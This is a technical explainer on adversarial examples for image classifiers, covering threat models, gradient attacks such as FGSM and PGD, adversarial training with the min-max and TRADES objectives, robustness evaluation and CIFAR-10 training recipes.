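# Adversarial training and randomized smoothing: building, certifying and testing defences against small input perturbations

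## Stating what the defence must withstand

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Typically, the input is a photograph that a neural network, a model that computes its answer through layers of weighted sums, labels correctly. After a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice, the network labels it as something else, often with high confidence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) noted in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defences failed soon after publication. Two approaches remain credible. In adversarial training, developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right answers on the altered inputs. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the network's most frequent answer. This makes it possible to prove that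 no change to the input within a certain distance can alter that answer.

No classifier can withstand every change, since an attacker free to do anything could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. A defence therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what changes attackers may make, what they want, and what they know about the model and its defence. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without it a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false.

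### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace adversarial machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave the message readable.

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented in 2013 and posted online in 2017) describes a general method for attacking classifiers whose score varies smoothly with the input. The attacker repeatedly takes a small step in the direction in which the score falls fastest, returning to the permitted distance whenever a step goes beyond it. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, this turned a "3" into an image that a linear classifier read as a "7". Biggio and colleagues also attacked detectors that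 identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing a keyword could break the file, so they only added keywords, and five to ten additions almost always got past a linear detector. Attackers without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 sample files.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that small changes to an image could make deep image-recognition networks misclassify it, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give a chosen wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, the altered versions were all labelled "ostrich". Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely separate data, so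 the weakness was hard to attribute to a flaw in one training run.

### Inputs, changes and budgets

A classifier f takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns a label. The loss L(x, y) measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label y, and training adjusts the network's weights to make it small. Attackers leave the weights alone and change the input. Their main tool is the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack most used in adversarial training, follows this gradient in repeated small steps.

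Call the change δ. Two measures of its size, or norms, cover most of the literature:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed for the perturbation δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds a δ no larger than ε for which f(x + δ) differs from the correct label y. A targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) is one particular wrong label.

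Attackers' knowledge matters as much as their budget. White-box attackers know the model, its weights and the defence in full, while black-box attackers can only submit inputs and observe the answers, sometimes with a limit on the number of tries. Secrecy gives weak protection, because adversarial examples made for one model can also fool others. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a review of real evasion cases, describes how outsiders trained a stand-in for the detector of the email-security company Proofpoint and used it to design adversarial examples.

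Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as fresh random noise for each input, as long as the noise distribution is public.

### How tiny changes add up

Take a classifier with 100 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. For one picture of a cat the total is 0.6, and this distance from zero is the margin. Attackers who may change each input by at most ε do the most damage by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. All 100 changes then push the total the same way:

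loss of margin = 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε

With ε = 0.05, the total falls by 0.5 and the answer is still "cat", with a margin of 0.1. With ε = 0.07, the total falls by 0.7, to −0.1, and the answer changes to "dog".

If the signs are random instead, each input at size 0.05 still moves the total by 0.005, up or down, but most of these movements cancel. The typical shift is 0.005 × √100 = 0.05, a tenth of the shift from the aligned change. Even at size 0.07, the answer would flip only if at least 93 of the 100 signs matched those an attacker would choose, which has a probability of roughly 1 in 10²⁰. The gap widens with the number of inputs n, because the aligned effect grows in proportion to n and the random effect only to √n.

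Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of common networks, which are designed that way because it makes them easier to train. The earlier guess had been that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause. If networks are nearly linear, a single step should be enough to fool them. The "fast gradient sign method" computes the input gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each input value by ε in that direction. It raised the error rate of a simple MNIST classifier to 99.9%, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

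Real networks also tolerate random noise much better than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to MNIST digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes with about one-sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy under random noise is therefore a poor measure of a model's resistance to an attacker.

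Similar behaviour occurs in convolutional networks, the classic design for images, in which each layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that one gradient step flips the answer of such a network with probability at least 0.95. For a typical input x with d values, the step has an ℓ2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, which is essentially the smallest possible. With 3,072 values, this is about 1.8% of the input's length, before multiplying by a constant that depends on the network. The proof shows that the network's score at the input is small, that its gradient is not, and that the gradient hardly changes over a short distance. Near the input, the network therefore behaves much like the linear classifier above, and a short gradient step is enough to move the score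 across zero.

"Most" here means untrained networks with random weights. The proof also assumes two classes, a fixed number of layers, and layers that do not widen much from one to the next. The function applied after each weighted sum must be smooth, which excludes ReLU, a popular function that replaces negative values with zero. Daniely's earlier *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) needed no limit on width, but it gave a larger distance to the adversarial examples and no method for finding them. Neither result rules out a successful defence, because neither covers trained networks. Both suggest that the weakness can arise without any flaw in the training data.

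### Three accuracies and two datasets

Researchers report three figures for a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack has searched for a harmful change within the budget. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within a stated radius alters the answer.

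Users want to know a model's true robustness, which is the share of inputs it classifies correctly under every allowed change. Computing this exactly is intractable in general. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack fools it on 400 of those, and a proof covers 350. Robust accuracy is then 50% and certified accuracy is 35%. The attack failed on the remaining 150 images and no proof covers them, but a better attack might succeed or a sharper method might supply a proof. True robustness is therefore between 35% and 50%. The two figures can be compared only if they are for the same model, norm and budget.

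Two collections of labelled photographs serve for most of these measurements. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, each 32 × 32 pixels, which makes 3,072 values per image. ImageNet, in its usual form, has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The budgets in common use are those of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *VanillaBench* (2026) calls the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set them as follows, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

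| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | none set |

Digital images typically store each value as one of 256 brightness levels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value by up to eight levels. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of about two levels in every value, or half the full range in a single value. Croce and colleagues took thresholds from earlier researchers, who chose them so that the correct label should stay the same under every allowed change.

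### Why this test, and what real attackers do

Small-norm budgets are widely used partly out of habit. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers shared the same unstated rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may change it by up to a fixed norm. They attributed this focus to how surprising the 2013 finding on deep networks was.

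A better reason to use a norm is that it defines exactly which changes are allowed, so researchers can test two defences on the same terms and know what a proof must cover. It also sets a minimum requirement. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-norm attacker does not match real threats, but argue that a model that fails against this attacker will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. In *Position* (2025), a critique of adversarial research on language models, Rando, Zhang and colleagues describe even this "toy" problem as still largely unsolved.

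The test is also useful outside security. A fault that occurs once in a billion cases has less than a 0.1% chance of appearing in a million random trials, but a deliberate search for the worst case may find it.

The small-norm budget is much weaker as a model of actual attackers. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers do not mind. Spammers compose an image from scratch. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Norms also match human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is nearly invisible, yet for most images it counts as a large change in any of the usual norms.

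Later evidence mostly supports them. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) concluded from real-world cases that attackers rely on simple tactics. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reports that attackers used blurring, cropping and misspelling against one deployed detector of phishing pages. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) reports that simple image edits, not tuned to any particular model, still break commercial content-moderation services. A model that is robust to every perturbation within its ℓ∞ budget could still be vulnerable to all of these tactics.

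Web agents, AI systems that browse and shop for a user, may face attackers who more closely fit the small-norm assumption. A dishonest seller controls a product photograph but needs it to look normal to human customers. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested such an attack with changes of at most 16/255. Compressing or blurring the images left its success rate above 75%. Random noise of up to 16/255 cut the rate to 45.7%, but the agents' accuracy on unattacked tasks fell to 58.5%.

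## Training a network on worst-case inputs

Ordinary training makes the loss small on unaltered images. Adversarial training aims to make it small on the worst images that an attacker could submit instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the new goal as a min-max objective, a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

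min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of perturbations within the budget, and E for the average over labelled images (x, y). The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The inner problem is the attacker's task of finding, for each image, the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose the weights that minimize the average of these worst losses.

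Objectives of this kind date back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 on. Before Mądry and colleagues, two groups had applied a version to neural networks, but only with one-step attacks, and one warned that the inner problem could be hard to solve. Mądry and colleagues added evidence that a longer search solves it well enough for training. Researchers still begin from their formula, as in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026).

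### Two ways to search for the worst change

The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. In symbols:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a truly linear model this solves the inner problem exactly. In a deep network the gradient can point elsewhere by the time the image has moved a distance ε. PGD therefore takes smaller steps of size α and computes the gradient afresh after each one:

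xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image to the nearest point in the allowed set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection clips each pixel's change to between −ε and ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, it scales the whole change down to length ε if it is longer than that.

The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading. Cevher (2023), in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, points out that the method increases the loss, and that practitioners usually repeat FGSM steps instead of following the gradient itself. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign, which makes the step size easier to choose because every pixel moves by the same known amount.

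### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step of 2 and seven steps, all in brightness levels out of 255. One round of training with these settings runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images and add a random offset between −8 and +8 to every pixel value.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
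3. Raise the value by 2 where the gradient is positive and lower it by 2 where the gradient is negative.
4. Cut any offset beyond ±8 back to the limit, and keep every value between 0 and 255.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the images have moved seven times.
6. Hold the final images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a little way against it.

A pixel with an original value of 100 might start with a random offset of +3. If its gradient is positive for the first three steps, the offset rises to 5, then 7, then 9, which the projection cuts back to 8, giving the pixel a value of 108. It stays there for the remaining four steps unless the gradient changes sign, in which case the offset drops to 6. The other 3,071 values in the image change at the same time, and each new gradient reflects all of these changes.

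The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights keep changing, and an image that fooled the network earlier may no longer do so. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several random starts per image within one pass, because training returns to each image many times and uses a new random start each time.

Training with seven attack steps requires eight gradient computations per weight update, seven for the attack and one for the update itself. Ordinary training requires only one, so this version takes roughly eight times as much computation. Later methods reduce this by shortening the search for worst-case inputs or reusing its gradients. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients* proposes to drop the search and penalise the network's response along directions computed from its pattern of active units.

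### Why the weights can follow the attacked image

Step 6 treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the weights. This appears to leave something out, because changing the weights also changes the perturbation that an attacker would choose.

The justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1966. Write φ(θ) for the largest loss over all allowed perturbations of one image. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains that largest loss, then

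∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

The gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst-case input. A small change in the weights may shift the worst-case input slightly, but that shift adds almost nothing to the loss, because the original input already maximized the loss within the perturbation budget.

The theorem requires a closed and bounded set of perturbations, which any norm budget provides. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must also exist everywhere and vary continuously, and the perturbation used must truly maximise the loss. The simple formula above also requires that there be only one maximiser. Each of these last three conditions can fail for real networks.

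Smoothness fails because ReLU has a kink at zero, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, also has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that training practically never lands exactly on a kink. The second failure, which matters more, is that PGD stops at a local peak when a higher one may exist elsewhere in the budget. They responded by applying the theorem to a smaller region in which the local peak is the highest point. The update then makes progress against the adversarial example that PGD found, but the argument does not extend to the rest of the allowed set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor inner solution can make the weight update misleading, and notes that people generally stop the inner search early.

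Mądry and colleagues did not require the third condition, a single maximiser. They wrongly stated as a corollary that moving the weights against the loss gradient at any maximiser would always lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* gives a counterexample in which such a move raises that loss, whatever the learning rate.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the worst loss, at 1. Changing the weights by a and b turns the two losses into 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − b. If the attack found only the first perturbation, training moves against the gradient of the first loss, say by a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.1, which is now the worst case. A smaller step in the same direction still raises the worst-case loss, but by less. Changing only a, by −0.1, would have lowered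 both losses to 0.9, but finding that direction requires both gradients.

The proof is faulty because it shows only that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, then assumes that moving the opposite way must lower it. That is true on a smooth slope but not at the bottom of a V, where moving either way raises the loss.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions* also proposes computing several maximisers and combining their gradients as a fix. On CIFAR-10, this raised robustness faster than plain PGD early in training, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales values using the current batch's statistics). Plain PGD training did better in networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a standard combination, and current theory does not explain why. According to Cevher, the missing guarantee of descent does not seem to matter in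 practice.

The repair's apparently much larger gain on text was mostly an illusion. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tested the repair on a classifier of film reviews, which kept 66.7% accuracy under one attack, against 20.1% for an ordinary model. The training had made the model so confident that its probabilities barely moved, which left the attack with little to guide its search. When the attack rescaled the model's outputs before searching, accuracy fell to 22.9%.

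The justification for updating the network with the gradient computed at the attacked image is mainly empirical. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the search for the worst-case perturbation is inexact, but reports that training this way still gives good robustness, at least against the kind of perturbation it used.

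### The experiments of 2017

Mądry and colleagues first tested whether PGD came close to the maximum of the inner problem. A deep network's loss can have many local maxima as a function of its input, so searches from different starting points could end at very different losses. For a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget and ran each search until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though they were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

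The searches ended at many separate peaks of similar height. The end points lay about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the loss dipped in the middle of a line between two of them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that a few isolated, much higher peaks could exist, but thought they would be hard to find with gradient-based methods.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also reports that robust classification needs a larger network. An ordinary classifier has to separate the training images from one another, while a robust one has to separate the boxes of allowed changes around them, which takes a more complicated boundary. After PGD training on MNIST, the smallest networks gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate.

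"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard network with a version ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. After PGD training, the extra width mostly helped recover accuracy on unaltered images, which rose from 79.4% to 87.3%. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The results for the wide network show how much the choice of training attack matters. The budget is 8/255 throughout:

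| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples did better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, but failed completely against PGD. It had learned specifically to handle the very restricted set of changes that FGSM produces. The problem is smaller with small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often close to linear over a short distance, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

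PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have since reached about 70% accuracy under attack at the same perturbation budget.

Adversarial training worked much better on MNIST. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network was 98.8% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under a 40-step attack from one random start, and to 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 starts. With ordinary training, the same architecture fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone.

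Part of this success probably comes from the dataset. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel below some threshold to zero, which wipes out small changes to dark pixels. Thresholding loses little of an MNIST digit because most of its pixels are near-black or near-white, but this shortcut doesn't work for photographs. Thresholding also doesn't fully explain the network's robustness, because when the researchers built features of this kind into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after attackers exceeded the training budget of 0.3.

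### Attacks that beat PGD

The clustered losses led Mądry and colleagues to a conjecture about first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss. If no such attack finds a much higher loss than PGD does, then a network that withstands PGD should withstand all of them.

A loss that stops rising is poor evidence that a gradient search has found the maximum. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested this directly with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. When too few steps raise the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far. On the CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues, it reached higher losses than fixed-step PGD did at any of seven step sizes, even though the fixed-step searches had levelled off.

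Accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines two of these improved searches with two other attacks, was only slightly lower than reported. It was 44.04% rather than 47.04% for the CIFAR-10 network, and 88.50% rather than 89.62% for the MNIST network. The strongest of the four attacks on MNIST was Square Attack, which makes random changes and uses no gradients.

*MNIST Challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) invited anyone to attack the MNIST network and released its weights that October. The team's own 100-step PGD attack reduced accuracy to 92.52% from a single start and 89.62% from 50 starts. By the time submissions closed in 2022, the best entry had reduced it to 88.00%. Using 50 starts instead of one therefore lowered accuracy by 2.90 points, more than the further 1.62 points achieved by the best entry. Final losses from different starts may cluster, but a slightly higher loss can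 flip the label of an image near the decision boundary.

The conjecture was close to right for these two networks, but it does not hold for defences in general. Croce and Hein tested 49 models from published papers, many of them evaluated mainly with PGD, and 13 lost more than ten percentage points of their reported robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 model kept 71.4% accuracy when the improved search maximised cross-entropy, but only 37.5% when it maximised a loss based on the gaps between the network's highest class scores. Both attacks use only gradients. Cross-entropy can fail as an attack's loss because its gradient almost vanishes once a network is extremely confident, even if a small change to the input would alter the answer. The models that held up best were trained with variants of adversarial training, so training directly against PGD is much better evidence of robustness than a good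 score against PGD.

### What an exact solution would guarantee

If the inner problem could be solved exactly, a low value of the objective would prove that the network is robust on most of the images. When the cross-entropy is below log 2, or about 0.69, the network gives the correct label a probability above one half, so its answer must be right. If even the largest loss within the budget is below 0.69, no allowed change can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The average worst-case loss also limits how many images can be vulnerable. If it is 0.07, at most about 10% of the images can have a worst-case loss of 0.69 or more.

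Even an exact solution may leave the value high, because the best achievable value depends on the network's design, and a small network may have no good setting of its weights. A low value on the training images also may not carry over to new ones.

The guarantee no longer holds if the search is approximate. The loss at any perturbation PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a proof of safety needs an upper bound. If PGD finds a loss of 0.3 for an image but misses a peak of 2, the image may be vulnerable even though its measured loss is well under the limit. Low measured losses can come from a robust network or from a weak search, and the training objective does not distinguish between them. The FGSM-trained network in the table above had low measured losses because the search was weak.

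*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) showed that maximising cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example even if the search finds the highest possible loss. Suppose a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can make one of two changes to a picture of a dog. The first change gives "dog" a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier still answers "dog", but the loss is 2.21. The second change gives "dog" 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, so the classifier answers "cat", but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first change, so the network is never trained on the second, which it misclassifies.

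A worst-case cross-entropy loss below 0.69 rules out every adversarial example, so Robey and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the usual objective voids all guarantees of robustness. But their criticism holds at higher losses, where lowering the worst-case cross-entropy need not lower the number of errors. A network that misclassifies more than half of its attacked test images has an average loss far above 0.69.

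Their remedy is to give the attacker a different goal. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation that gives the largest difference. The difference can become positive only if an adversarial example exists. The defender still minimises cross-entropy. Cevher, a co-author, presents results for CIFAR-10 in which the final network from the 20-step version had 45.3% accuracy under a strong attack, against 42.6% for ordinary PGD training. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 81.7% against 83.2%. The gain is modest for a method that runs a separate search for each of nine wrong classes.

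Even with the better goal, the attacker has to maximise a function with many peaks, so a search that finds no positive difference doesn't prove that none exists. Optimisation theory offers little help so far. *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex nonconcave minimax problems* (2026) notes progress on min-max problems where at least one of the two sides has a simple shape with a single peak or valley. Neither side has such a shape in adversarial training of a deep network, and problems of that kind have been studied less.

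## Choosing the training settings and spotting failed runs

Developers choose the settings for adversarial training largely by experiment because theory provides little guidance. They pick a loss, an attack, a perturbation budget, a network and a set of images, and decide whether to average the weights and when to stop. Poor choices can lower robust accuracy by several points, and some runs lose nearly all of it while the training loss still looks normal.

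### The TRADES loss

The min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues trains only on attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a widely used alternative called TRADES. They divided a network's errors under attack into two groups. Some images are misclassified even without an attack, while others are classified correctly but lie so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can flip the answer. TRADES has one term for each group:

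L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network outputs for x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the loss in this form. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy in the second term, wrote 1/λ for β, and allowed the two outputs in either order.

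The weight β controls how much clean performance training sacrifices for more stable predictions. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, while network B gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Network A has the lower clean loss (0.11 against 0.36) but the higher divergence (0.31 against 0.02). With β = 0.5, the total loss is 0.26 for A and 0.37 for B, so training favours A. With β = 5, the totals are 1.66 and 0.47, so training favours B.

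Zhang and colleagues measured this trade on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a network of about 11 million weights, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255):

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 3 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.

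The attack inside TRADES searches for the largest change in the output without using the label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack first adds a little random noise to get a nonzero gradient. Because the second term needs no label, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

TRADES does not always beat plain PGD training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had 46.98% accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD training had 44.28%. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, TRADES had 14.80% and PGD training had 16.42%.

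### Attack steps and budget

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports how the number of attack steps affects training time and accuracy for a small MNIST network. An epoch, one pass through the training images, took 110.5 seconds with 40 attack steps and would take about 13.4 seconds with three. At the training budget, the 40-step network had 96.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and the three-step network had 96.2%. At twice that budget, the gap was 3.5 points. MNIST is an easy dataset, so these results are weak evidence of how many steps photographs need. Ten steps are common practice on CIFAR-10, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

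Developers usually train with the perturbation budget they will test against, and apply it to every image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) questioned using the same budget for every image. They identified training images so close to the decision boundary that an attack with a tenth of the budget could change the network's answer. Shrinking the perturbations on these images barely affected robustness, while shrinking them on the other images seriously reduced it. A suitable smaller size for the images near the boundary also improved clean accuracy.

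*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat hard examples differently from easy ones. In its simplified model, the useful signal in a hard example is weaker than the perturbation budget, so an attacker can reverse it. Adding more hard examples to the training set then raises clean accuracy on hard test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the budget can also be large enough for training attacks to make some labels wrong, because the altered images no longer show the labelled object.

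### Network size and extra images

Like Mądry and colleagues, Gonçalves and colleagues found that larger networks become more robust. With plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached 44.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and WideResNet-34-10 reached 48.18%. The WideResNet has about four times as many weights and needs twelve times as much computation per image.

A large network can still be the wrong choice if the computation it needs would be better used to train on more images. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the training computation of an earlier record-holder with 267 million weights, but used a network with 79 million weights and more images. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point more than the larger one. They also predict from their fitted formulas that a network half the most efficient size needs only about 10% more training computation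 to reach the same loss. The extra training is worthwhile for a network that will be used heavily, because each prediction takes less computation.

Robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, as *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Developers now make up the shortage with synthetic images, mostly from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. Researchers measure the quality of these images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID means better images. In experiments by Bartoldson and colleagues, one generator had an FID of 35.54 with five steps and 1.82 with twenty. Better images reduced the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation. With the worst images, extra computation was better used mainly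 for a larger network, while with good ones the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their strongest networks on one real image for every seven generated ones. A network trained only on generated images still reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, so real images were not essential.

### Weight averaging and stopping time

Weight averaging is probably the cheapest improvement available. Alongside the weights w that training updates, the developer keeps a running average w̄ and tests the network with that average:

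w̄ ← τ · w̄ + (1 − τ) · w

With τ = 0.995 and an update after every batch, the average mostly reflects the last 200 or so updates. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists benchmark results for PGD training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.33% without averaging and 50.49% with it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 21.44% without averaging and 26.90% with it.

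The final weights are often not the most robust. Practitioners therefore usually set aside some training images for validation, attack them after every epoch, and keep the weights with the highest robust accuracy. In the benchmark that Pan used, the validation set is 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the attack is 10-step PGD. Training loss and clean accuracy cannot replace this check because both can improve while robustness declines.

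### A leading recipe and its cost

Bartoldson and colleagues combined these choices as follows, building on the 2023 paper *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*:

| Setting | Choice for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Attack during training | 10 PGD steps of 2/255 |
| Loss | TRADES with β = 5 |
| Label smoothing | 0.1 |
| Weight averaging | τ = 0.995 |
| Network | WideResNet with a smooth activation function (SiLU) |
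| Images | Diffusion-generated, usually with one real image per seven generated |
| Batch size | 1,024 for up to 10 million images, 2,048 above that |
| Learning rate | 0.3 for up to 10 million images, falling to 0.1 for 300 million |

Label smoothing takes a tenth of the target probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over the classes, so training pushes the network less strongly towards extreme confidence.

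Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 500 million images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack.

To compare costs, Bartoldson and colleagues took as their unit one forward pass, in which the network computes its output for a batch. An ordinary training iteration costs about three units: one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass that computes the gradients. The recipe costs about 27:

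- The attack needs the clean output as a reference, which costs 1.
- Each of the ten attack steps costs 2, for a total of 20. The backward pass is cheaper here because it computes gradients only for the pixels and not for the weights.
- The loss needs the outputs on the clean and the attacked images, which costs 2.
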